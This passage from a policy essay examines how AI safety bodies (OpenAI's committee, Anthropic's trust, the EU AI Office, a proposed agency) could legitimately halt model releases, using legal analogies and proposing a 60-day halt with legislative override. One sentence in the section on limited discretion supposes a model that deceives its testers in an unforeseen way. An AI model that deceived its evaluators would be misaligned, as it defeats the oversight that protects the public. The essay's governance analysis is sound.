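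Before he joined the board, Yoshino worried that it might serve as a "heat shield" for Meta. An AI company could likewise point to its board's reasoned opinions on minor matters while the most dangerous decisions never reached the board. The members of an AI board should therefore be able to choose which decisions they review.

### What AI safety bodies publish

The existing AI safety bodies publish much less than the Oversight Board does.

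| Body | What the public can learn | What remains private |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Its decisions and reasons, its advice and Meta's replies | Its discussions and who sat on each panel |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Its members, its general powers and the fact that it formally requested two delays | Which models it delayed, when and why |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its members, the directors it elects and the rules in the company's charter | Its discussions and any advice it gives; its governing agreement was also private in October 2026 |
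| European Commission | The law it applies; any binding decision must state reasons | Business secrets and other confidential evidence |

The public knows about the two OpenAI delays only because Elon Musk sued the company and Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified at the trial. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, notes that Kolter also said the committee's requests for information had delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody at the company had resisted. This is encouraging, but the public should not have to learn from a lawsuit that a committee is working. The committee could have announced that it had delayed a model by three weeks because some safety tests were incomplete, and this would not have helped an attacker.

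The campaign also wants OpenAI to publish the document that defines the committee's authority. Without it, outsiders do not know which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions and so need the committee's approval. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require an annual public report on its progress toward its mission. The campaign asked for the first report to cover the committee's delays, its staff and how it learned of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

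Yoshino and Lemos say that Anthropic's trust operates in "near-total opacity". The trust makes few formal decisions apart from choosing directors, so it might have little to put in a published opinion. But it could explain why it chose directors with certain skills, or what it did when the company notified it of an important change.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed a commitment not to train or deploy models unless adequate safeguards were in place, according to Just Security. Its chief scientist said that such a promise no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is a substantive reason, and a critic can test it by asking how close the competitors were. A reviewer applying *State Farm* would also ask whether Anthropic had considered keeping part of the commitment, such as the part about deployment. But no outside reviewer could make the company answer.

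### When reasons could reveal dangerous knowledge

Publishing full reasons can reveal information that should stay secret. Suppose a committee halts a model because the model has found a new way to break into hospital computers. A detailed explanation could teach criminals the method even if the model never leaves the company. Explaining an approval can be risky too, because a precise description of a model's safeguards may help people get around them.

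Companies also have trade secrets to protect. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which Mashaw quotes, gives people a right to see the file on their own case but makes an exception for "professional and business secrecy". Trade secrets are usually the easier problem, because to judge a halt the public needs to know what a model can do and how well the company can control it, but seldom how the company built it.

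In 2011, two teams of scientists, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wanted to publish their work on bird flu viruses they had altered so that they could spread between mammals. The US government consulted its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of experts who could advise the journals but not stop them from publishing. In December, the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general findings and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

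In March 2012 the board met again in private, read revised versions of the papers and heard a classified briefing. It now voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 votes to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. It said the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable someone to do harm, and that the findings might help countries watch for dangerous viruses. Both papers came out within three months.

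The board had explained its change of mind, as *State Farm* would require, but outsiders could not check the explanation. They had not heard the briefing, and they could not read the revised papers until publication, which was irreversible. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained in a letter that the meeting's organizers had favored speakers who wanted publication. The government agency that ran the board denied this. People who had only the board's public statement could not easily tell who was right.

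The public still learned from the vote count that a third of the voting members opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full, and the count revealed nothing about the virus. A safety body could also publish its votes, even when it had to keep most of its evidence secret.

### Redaction, sealed annexes and delay

A safety body could publish a report that omits the dangerous details but still states the kind of danger, the standard the model failed, the strength of the evidence and what the company would have to do to end the halt. This would be enough to show whether the body treated similar models alike, but not whether the test was any good.

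Redaction also lets a body hide its own mistakes. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the US Air Force withhold a report on a plane crash from the widows of three men killed in it. The Air Force said the report would reveal military secrets, and the justices accepted this without reading the report. It became public decades later, and it described poor maintenance and contained little about the plane's secret equipment.

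The usual remedy is to put the secret evidence in a sealed annex that a reviewer with a security clearance can read. The reviewer could then tell the public whether the evidence supports the decision and whether the redactions are justified. But a reviewer who hears only one side may miss a lot. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court considers secret requests to monitor suspected spies, usually without anyone to argue against them. Its judges approved four requests to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign, and in 2019 an official investigation found 17 significant errors or omissions in them.

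Britain deals with this by appointing security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, to challenge secret evidence on behalf of the person it concerns. They generally cannot discuss the evidence with that person after seeing it, so they may not learn that he has an innocent explanation. An AI company's own experts would already know most of the evidence against its model. The public needs an advocate most, because it bears the risk when a safety body secretly approves a release. Somebody other than the company would have to choose that advocate.

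The bird flu case also shows that a body should arrange secure access to withheld details in advance. The board's original advice depended on giving those details privately to scientists and health officials who needed them. The government could not find a practical way to do this, partly because of laws on exports and on public access to official records. This made it harder to defend leaving the details out.

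Delayed publication works well when disclosure would be dangerous only for a limited time. For example, a company can often fix a software flaw within months, after which a full explanation does little harm. The US Federal Reserve publishes minutes of its interest rate meetings after three weeks and complete transcripts after about five years. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found that after its officials learned in 1993 that transcripts would become public, less experienced members prepared more thoroughly but became more reluctant to disagree with their colleagues. A safety body might therefore do better to publish its reasons and any dissents than full transcripts of its discussions.

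Some biological knowledge may never be safe to publish, and a body could keep delaying the publication of its reasons to avoid embarrassment. This would be harder if the body set the publication date when it made the decision and needed an outside reviewer's consent to postpone it. Delayed publication also doesn't help someone who wants to stop a release before it happens, so it works better for explaining decisions to halt than decisions to approve.

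### Rationalization and the need for sanctions

People can decide first and look for reasons afterwards. Schauer describes the Legal Realists, a group of American legal scholars who thought judges commonly do this. Later evidence suggests that it depends on the court. Legal rules explain a fair amount of what lower courts decide, but much less at the Supreme Court, where the law is often unclear and the justices have strong views about the issues.

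A safety body that decides whether to stop a powerful AI model is like the Supreme Court in that its published reasons may reveal little about what persuaded its members. The body has few precedents, and its members probably held strong opinions about AI before they joined. But even an insincere reason limits what the body can do next, as long as someone keeps track. Outsiders can check whether the reasons it gave for past decisions would have predicted its later ones, particularly when following them was expensive for the company.

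For published reasons to hold a body accountable, somebody must also be able to act when the reasons are bad. GPSA's *Social Accountability and the Effectiveness of Sanctions* (2022), a background paper on public services, reports a widespread view that transparency is less effective without sanctions, and examines how strong the evidence is. Mashaw's account of officials suggests why the view is plausible. Officials explain themselves to their superiors, to courts and to legislators because those people can make their lives unpleasant, but members of the public usually can't.

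The Oversight Board's advice is a partial exception. Meta has accepted much of it, although the board cannot punish a refusal. Meta's duty to reply in public probably helps, since a refusal without a good reason looks bad. But Meta could refuse to suspend Hun Sen's accounts and face only criticism. Criticism might not deter a company with a model worth billions of dollars.

A court can send a badly reasoned decision back to a US agency or the European Commission for reconsideration. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general have not made its committee explain its delays to the public. If Anthropic's trustees gave poor reasons, or none, any power to override them would lie with the company's shareholders, who may accept a poor explanation if the trustees allow a model to be released.

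## Design features that could make a veto legitimate

The people who set up a safety body can answer many of the objections to it through its design, though nearly every feature has a drawback. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) is an early catalogue of the options. It covers five choices for a board that oversees an AI company's conduct: its responsibilities, legal form, members, decision-making (including whether its decisions are binding) and resources. Such a board could advise the directors, review releases or receive reports from whistleblowers. If it had enough power, it could veto a release or at least delay it.

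Schuett and colleagues also describe two boards that failed. Google shut down an AI advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests about some of its members. At Axon, the maker of the Taser, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board resigned when the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting them. The board could only advise, so resigning was the strongest response its members had.

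The catalogue is meant to reduce risk. A board could reduce risk and still lack the right to decide for other people, so a legitimate veto needs other features too, most importantly a way for someone else to reverse it.

### A narrow mandate and a power only to delay

Tucker's conditions favor a law that specifies the danger, the test and the result that triggers a halt. Such a law addresses most of the majoritarian objection, because elected representatives decide how much risk is acceptable. However, companies may train their models to pass that test without making them much safer, and the law will omit dangers nobody has foreseen.

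A private body can publish the conditions under which it would use its veto, even though it cannot give itself a legal mandate. OpenAI's committee, for example, could announce which test results would lead it to halt a model, and the public could then check whether it halted models that produced those results.

A body that can only delay decisions also needs less justification than one that can make them. Britain's unelected House of Lords can delay most bills from the elected House of Commons for about a year but cannot block them permanently. An unelected chamber with a permanent veto would be much harder to defend.

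A safety body could take control of a model's design by refusing to end a halt until the company made the changes it wanted. The law could prevent this by requiring the body to specify the result a model must achieve and letting the company decide how to achieve it. Under this rule, the body will sometimes know the best repair, such as removing certain biology papers from the training data, but be unable to require it.

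### Who appoints the members and who can remove them

If several independent groups each choose some of the members, no single group can fill the body with its allies. This partly answers the suspicion that the experts on a safety body all share the same bias. But members may come to see themselves as delegates of whoever chose them, and a divided body may be unable to decide anything.

American law limits who can appoint the members of a public agency. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court held that leaders of Congress could not appoint members of an agency that enforces the law. The president would therefore normally appoint the members of an agency that could halt AI models, although Congress could require the Senate's consent. A private company has more freedom, and could let a national academy of sciences, a group of universities and a state's attorney general each choose some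 members of such a body.

Fixed terms protect members from pressure by people who want a different decision. Yoshino and Lemos recommend staggered terms with removal only for cause, and criticize the one-year terms of Anthropic's trustees. If a public body had seven members serving seven-year terms, with one term ending each year, a newly elected president would need four years to choose a majority. The body would be hard to capture quickly but would gradually follow elections, as Dahl thought the Supreme Court did.

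The drawback is that a stubborn or mediocre member may stay for years. Staggered terms would also protect an agency less in the United States, where a president could dismiss all seven members in one day after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

### Staff, money and access to models

In the calculation about two vetoes, a safety body that missed 90 per cent of the dangers management had missed did no better than it would have by halting models at random. To do better, a body needs its own testers and direct access to the models. It also needs money that the company can't withdraw after an unwelcome decision. Meta, for example, pays for its Oversight Board through a trust that it funds several years in advance. Congress could fund an agency by charging AI companies a fee.

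These resources strengthen the argument from better judgment, but each additional person with access to a model might leak or steal it.

### Reasons, outside review and expiry

Publishing reasons and allowing outside review addresses the complaint that nobody can hold the members to account. Both take time, and some reasons have to stay confidential. Yoshino and Lemos would add a duty to act, so that members could not avoid a difficult case by ignoring it.

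Automatic expiry answers the objection that a veto favors the status quo. If a halt ends unless someone renews it, a body cannot keep a model off the market for years by doing nothing.

Expiry can be a burden when a real danger takes a long time to fix. US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, and let it fly again in November 2020. Under a 60-day limit, they would have had to renew the grounding ten times, and one missed renewal could have put the aircraft back in service.

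### Who has the last word

A legislature can reverse a court's decision by an ordinary vote under weak-form review, but not under strong-form review. *The New Commonwealth Model of Constitutionalism* (Gardbaum, 2013) describes a middle way between supreme courts and supreme legislatures, which Canada adopted in 1982, New Zealand in 1990 and the United Kingdom in 1998. Before the legislature votes on a bill, the government has to consider whether it conflicts with protected rights and tell the legislature if it does. After the bill becomes law, courts can review it, but an ordinary majority of the legislature can have the final word. The legislature has no duty to use this power, and may choose not to if it finds the court's reasoning persuasive.

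Some scholars think the United States has something similar, because Congress often responds to a court defeat by passing a new law. Gardbaum disagrees, because Congress can't revive a law that the Supreme Court has struck down without amending the Constitution, and the Court can strike down the new law too.

Gardbaum argues that judicial review is easier to justify once courts no longer have the final word. The same should be true of a safety body whose halts can be reversed by an elected body. The safety body's members would only have to show that they are entitled to impose a delay on everyone, rather than to make the final decision.

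It matters a great deal what happens if the legislature does nothing, which is common when legislators are busy or divided.

| Country | What a court can do | If the legislature does nothing | Similar rule for an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strike down a law | The law has no effect, and an ordinary vote cannot revive it | A halt that no ordinary vote can end |
| Canada | Strike down a law | The law has no effect, but an ordinary vote can usually revive it for five years at a time | A halt that lasts until an elected body ends it |
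| United Kingdom | Declare a law incompatible with human rights | The law stays in force | A warning, after which the release goes ahead unless an elected body stops it |

Tushnet writes in *The Relation Between Political Constitutionalism and Weak-Form Judicial Review* that legislators may overlook a problem because building a coalition takes all their effort, or because nobody can foresee how the law will apply to a particular case. A court can then point out the problem. A safety body could likewise alert Congress to a model unlike anything legislators had in mind when they wrote the law.

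### Canada's notwithstanding clause

Section 33 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the notwithstanding clause, lets the federal parliament or a provincial legislature declare that a law will operate despite certain Charter rights. Department of Justice Canada's *Section 33* explains that these include freedom of expression, legal rights such as protection from unreasonable searches, and equality rights. The clause does not apply to the right to vote, the right to move between provinces or language rights. A declaration expires after five years, and the legislature may renew it for another five. A Canadian legislature can normally sit for at most five years, so voters get an election before each renewal.

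The clause was a compromise. Several provincial premiers refused to accept a charter that gave judges the last word, and Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau, who disliked the clause, insisted on the five-year limit. Some negotiators wanted using it to require a 60 per cent majority, but the final text requires only a simple majority.

*Weak-Form Judicial Review and American Exceptionalism* argues that Commonwealth legislatures have rarely, if ever, used powers of this kind, but that is no longer true of Canada. Legislatures there used the notwithstanding clause 14 times from 1982 to 2017, four of them outside Quebec, and another 12 times from 2018 to 2026, eight of them outside Quebec. Counts vary because one statute can contain several declarations. Koshan (2026), in *The Notwithstanding Clause x 4 in Alberta*, counts four uses by Alberta within a month in late 2025, in two statutes, one of which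 ended a teachers' strike. Waldron's 2006 classification of Canada's system as strong-form therefore looks out of date.

Canada's experience with its notwithstanding clause suggests that overriding an AI safety halt should require published reasons and a minimum period of debate. A legislature that invokes the clause does not have to justify doing so, and about half of the bills that have used it since 2018 passed with little debate, often in less than a week.

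Canadian legislatures can also use the clause before any court has ruled. Quebec did this with its secularism law, known as Bill 21, which bans some public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld this pre-emptive use on 27 November 2026, as CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026) reports. A pre-emptive override would let a legislature exempt an AI model from any halt before the safety body had tested it. The override should therefore be available only after the body has halted a model and explained why.

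The Supreme Court of Canada ruled in *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026) that using the notwithstanding clause does not stop a court from declaring a law inconsistent with the Charter. The law stays in force, but voters learn what the judges think of it. *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* (Mach, 2026) reports that lawyers think this could lead to more challenges. According to *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding* (Hartery, 2026), the court will hear another case, largely about such declarations, in March 2027. A safety body whose halt has been reversed should similarly remain free to publish its opinion of the model.

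Unlike a Canadian override of a right, a legislature's override of a halt may be impossible to correct. The Canadian law lapses after five years, and a newly elected legislature can decline to renew it, but no later legislature can undo a catastrophe that the model has caused.

### Overrides held by legislatures, shareholders and employees

Members of a safety body will pay attention to whoever can override their decisions, even if that power is never used. Whom the body answers to therefore depends largely on who holds that power.

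| Who holds the override | Whom the body answers to | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legislature | The voters of one country | Voters have an equal say in choosing it | It may be slow, and foreigners have no vote |
| Shareholders | The company's owners, in proportion to their votes | They can act if the body is careless or pursues a private cause | They profit from a release |
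| Employees | The people who build the models | They know the evidence well | Their jobs and shares may depend on a release |

The lawyers who drafted Anthropic's trust called the shareholders' power to amend it "a kind of failsafe", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. This power addresses the investors' objection to mission guardians, but it does nothing for the public, and it makes the trustees partly accountable to the founders they are supposed to check.

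If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's employees can help the founders overrule the trust, the trustees partly answer to employees too. Employees may be more worried about safety than outside investors are, and they would be among the first to notice if the trustees had misunderstood a test. But many would lose money in a long halt, and managers decide who gets promoted. OpenAI's staff had no formal override in 2023, but they still helped reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman.

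A company could use its employees' knowledge more safely by letting them object to the committee's approvals without letting them release a model that the committee has stopped. For example, if a tenth of the safety staff objected to an approval, the committee might have to reconsider it before the release.

Of these three groups, only a legislature can give Waldron's citizen a reasonable answer when she asks why others should decide instead of her. Elected officials could also have the power to override a private body. OpenAI could agree with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a halt would lapse after a set period unless one of them extended it. The committee would then answer to voters in two states, who outnumber OpenAI's board but are still a small part of humanity.

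### A 60-day halt

Suppose Congress creates an agency that can halt a model for 60 days if it fails a published test. A company wants to release a new model, and the agency's testers find that most novices who use it can complete the main steps of making a dangerous virus. Hardly any can do so without it. The law could then set out the following steps:

1. On day 1 the agency halts the release and announces which limit the model exceeded. It gives the dangerous details only to a reviewer with a security clearance.
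2. The company can submit its own tests or repair the model at any time. If the repaired model passes, the halt ends.
3. By day 30 the reviewer reports publicly on whether the evidence supports the halt.
4. Between day 30 and day 60 Congress votes on whether to extend the halt for six months.
5. At the end of day 60 the halt lapses unless an extension has become law. The agency cannot halt the same model again without new evidence.

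Congress might never vote, so the law should guarantee a vote. Congress already has a fast procedure for cancelling new regulations. It limits debate so that a minority of senators cannot block the vote.

The president would also have a say, because an extension would have to be an ordinary law, which needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a presidential veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let one house of Congress reverse an official's decision. Congress went on creating hundreds of similar rules, as Gardbaum notes, but a company could challenge an extension that relied on one. In 2027 a Democratic Congress could vote to extend a halt and President Trump could veto the extension. Without the votes to override him, the model would be released even though both houses wanted it stopped.

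The law also has to define exactly what the time limit covers. Since 1973 a US president who sends forces into hostilities has had to withdraw them within about 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011 the Obama administration continued its air campaign in Libya beyond that limit, arguing that the operation did not count as "hostilities". An AI company might similarly make small changes to a halted model and call it a new one, so a halt should cover every version that the company derives from the same training run.

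If the agency halts a safe model by mistake, the halt ends after 60 days without anyone having to vote. At $20 million a day in sales, the company would lose about $1.2 billion. Patients who needed the model might suffer harm that nobody could make up for, and a less careful rival might gain two months. These harms are serious, but much smaller than those of a permanent ban.

If the agency instead approves a dangerous model by mistake, the override does not help, because there is no halt for Congress to extend. Canada's clause has the same limitation, since a legislature needs it only when a court has struck down a law or might do so. The agency could reduce the risk of a mistaken approval by publishing each decision 14 days before the model's release. In that time, two of its members, or the outside reviewer, could demand a second set of tests. This would delay every safe model by two weeks.

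### Whether an override defeats the veto when it matters most

Congress may also let the halt lapse when the agency is right that a model is dangerous. A company that expects to earn billions from the model can spend heavily to persuade legislators to do so. The model's supporters would only need to keep an extension from becoming law, which they could do without winning a vote.

In the earlier calculation, the safety body prevented 21 disasters and wrongly halted 891 safe models, at an assumed cost of $5 billion per wrongful halt. Suppose a 60-day limit reduces that cost to $1.2 billion, but half of the dangerous models are released unrepaired when their halts expire. The veto would then prevent only half as many disasters, but the cost per disaster above which it is worthwhile would fall from $212 billion to about $102 billion. The time limit would therefore make the veto easier to justify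 for moderately large harms.

With these figures, the permanent halt prevents about ten more disasters than the 60-day halt, and it does more good if a disaster costs more than about $322 billion. A disaster that killed most of humanity would be far worse than that, so the objection is sound for civilization-scale decisions.

One response is to let a halt for a civilization-scale risk continue by default until Congress passes a law to end it, as a Canadian court's ruling stands until the legislature acts. A majority in Congress could still end the halt, but the company's supporters would have to win a public vote there. To justify this stronger power, the law could require five of the agency's seven members to agree to the halt and a reviewer to confirm the evidence every six months.

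The danger of this arrangement is that a halt might last for years if Congress could not agree to end it. A president who supported the halt could also veto a law ending it. No procedure can force a divided legislature to decide, so someone has to bear the consequences of its indecision. If the worst outcome of a release is irreversible, it seems fairer to let the delay continue than to let the release go ahead by default. For lesser dangers, where people can repair most of the harm, the halt should lapse.

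### Whether a body with little discretion would be useless

A body that can act only after a model fails a fixed test, and only for 60 days, may seem to do little more than apply a checklist. If a new model deceived its testers in a way no one had foreseen, the body might have to approve the model because it had passed every test listed in the law.

A body with limited powers can still have a lot of influence. British governments have usually changed the law after a court's declaration of incompatibility, although they did not have to. One exception was prisoners' right to vote, which successive governments resisted for about ten years before making only small changes. Israel's commissioner for future generations also gained influence from the power to ask for time. A delay gives journalists, scientists and legislators time to examine a decision that a company might otherwise have made in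 private.

The body needs some discretion to respond to unforeseen dangers, though it can be small. The law could let five of the seven members halt a model once, for 14 days, because of a danger that is not on the published list. They would have to describe the danger and propose a test for it. Congress, or an agency acting under rules set by Congress, could then add the test to the list. Two weeks may be too short to understand a new kind of danger, but a longer discretionary halt would bring back the objection that unelected officials are deciding how much risk is acceptable.

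### How four bodies compare

The aviation-style agency in this table is the one Amodei proposed in June 2026. Where the proposal doesn't specify a rule, the agency is scored as if the usual rules for US agencies applied.

| Feature | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's committee | EU AI Office | Aviation-style agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate with a narrow, published trigger | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
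| Power to delay but not to direct | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Several independent appointers | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Fixed terms, with removal only for cause | No | Unknown | Partly | No |
| Its own staff, money and access to models | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Published reasons | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Outside review | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic expiry | No | No | No | No |
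| Override by an elected body | No | No | Partly | Partly |

The trust scores "no" on power because the directors it elects can control everything the company does. It scores "no" on appointment because existing trustees choose new ones. Anthropic says they do so "in consultation with" the company, but the company is hardly an independent source. The trust scores "partly" on resources because it has a right to advance notice of some decisions but no known staff of its own. AI Lab Watch notes that the company and some long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement, but neither is an outside reviewer.

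OpenAI's committee gets "partly" for its mandate because OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general give the committee a legal basis but no specific trigger. The committee can require safety measures as well as halt a model, so its power goes beyond delay. The attorneys general can object if OpenAI breaks the agreements, but they do not routinely review the committee's decisions. Its members' term length is "unknown" because OpenAI has not published the document that defines the committee's authority.

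The EU AI Office acts under a statute, but the Commission can order a recall whenever it considers one "necessary and appropriate", which is a vague trigger. The Commission can also tell a company to reduce a risk, which goes beyond delay. National governments and the European Parliament jointly choose the commissioners, who control the office. Commissioners serve for five years, but the Parliament can dismiss all of them at once for political reasons. This power gives the Parliament some influence over a recall, but no procedure for reversing one. The office must explain a binding decision against a company, but it has no general duty to explain why it left a model alone.

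The aviation-style agency would cover only four named risks, but Amodei did not define the "unacceptable" level of risk that would trigger a block. The agency gets a "yes" for limited power only in the June version, because the adjustable waiting period proposed in November would let it help set the pace of the whole industry. The president and the Senate would both help appoint its head, although the same party often controls both. Its resources are uncertain because Congress could cut its budget and private testers might depend on fees from the companies they test. Courts would make it explain its blocks but rarely its approvals. Congress could always pass a law to permit a blocked model, but the proposal has no procedure to guarantee a vote.
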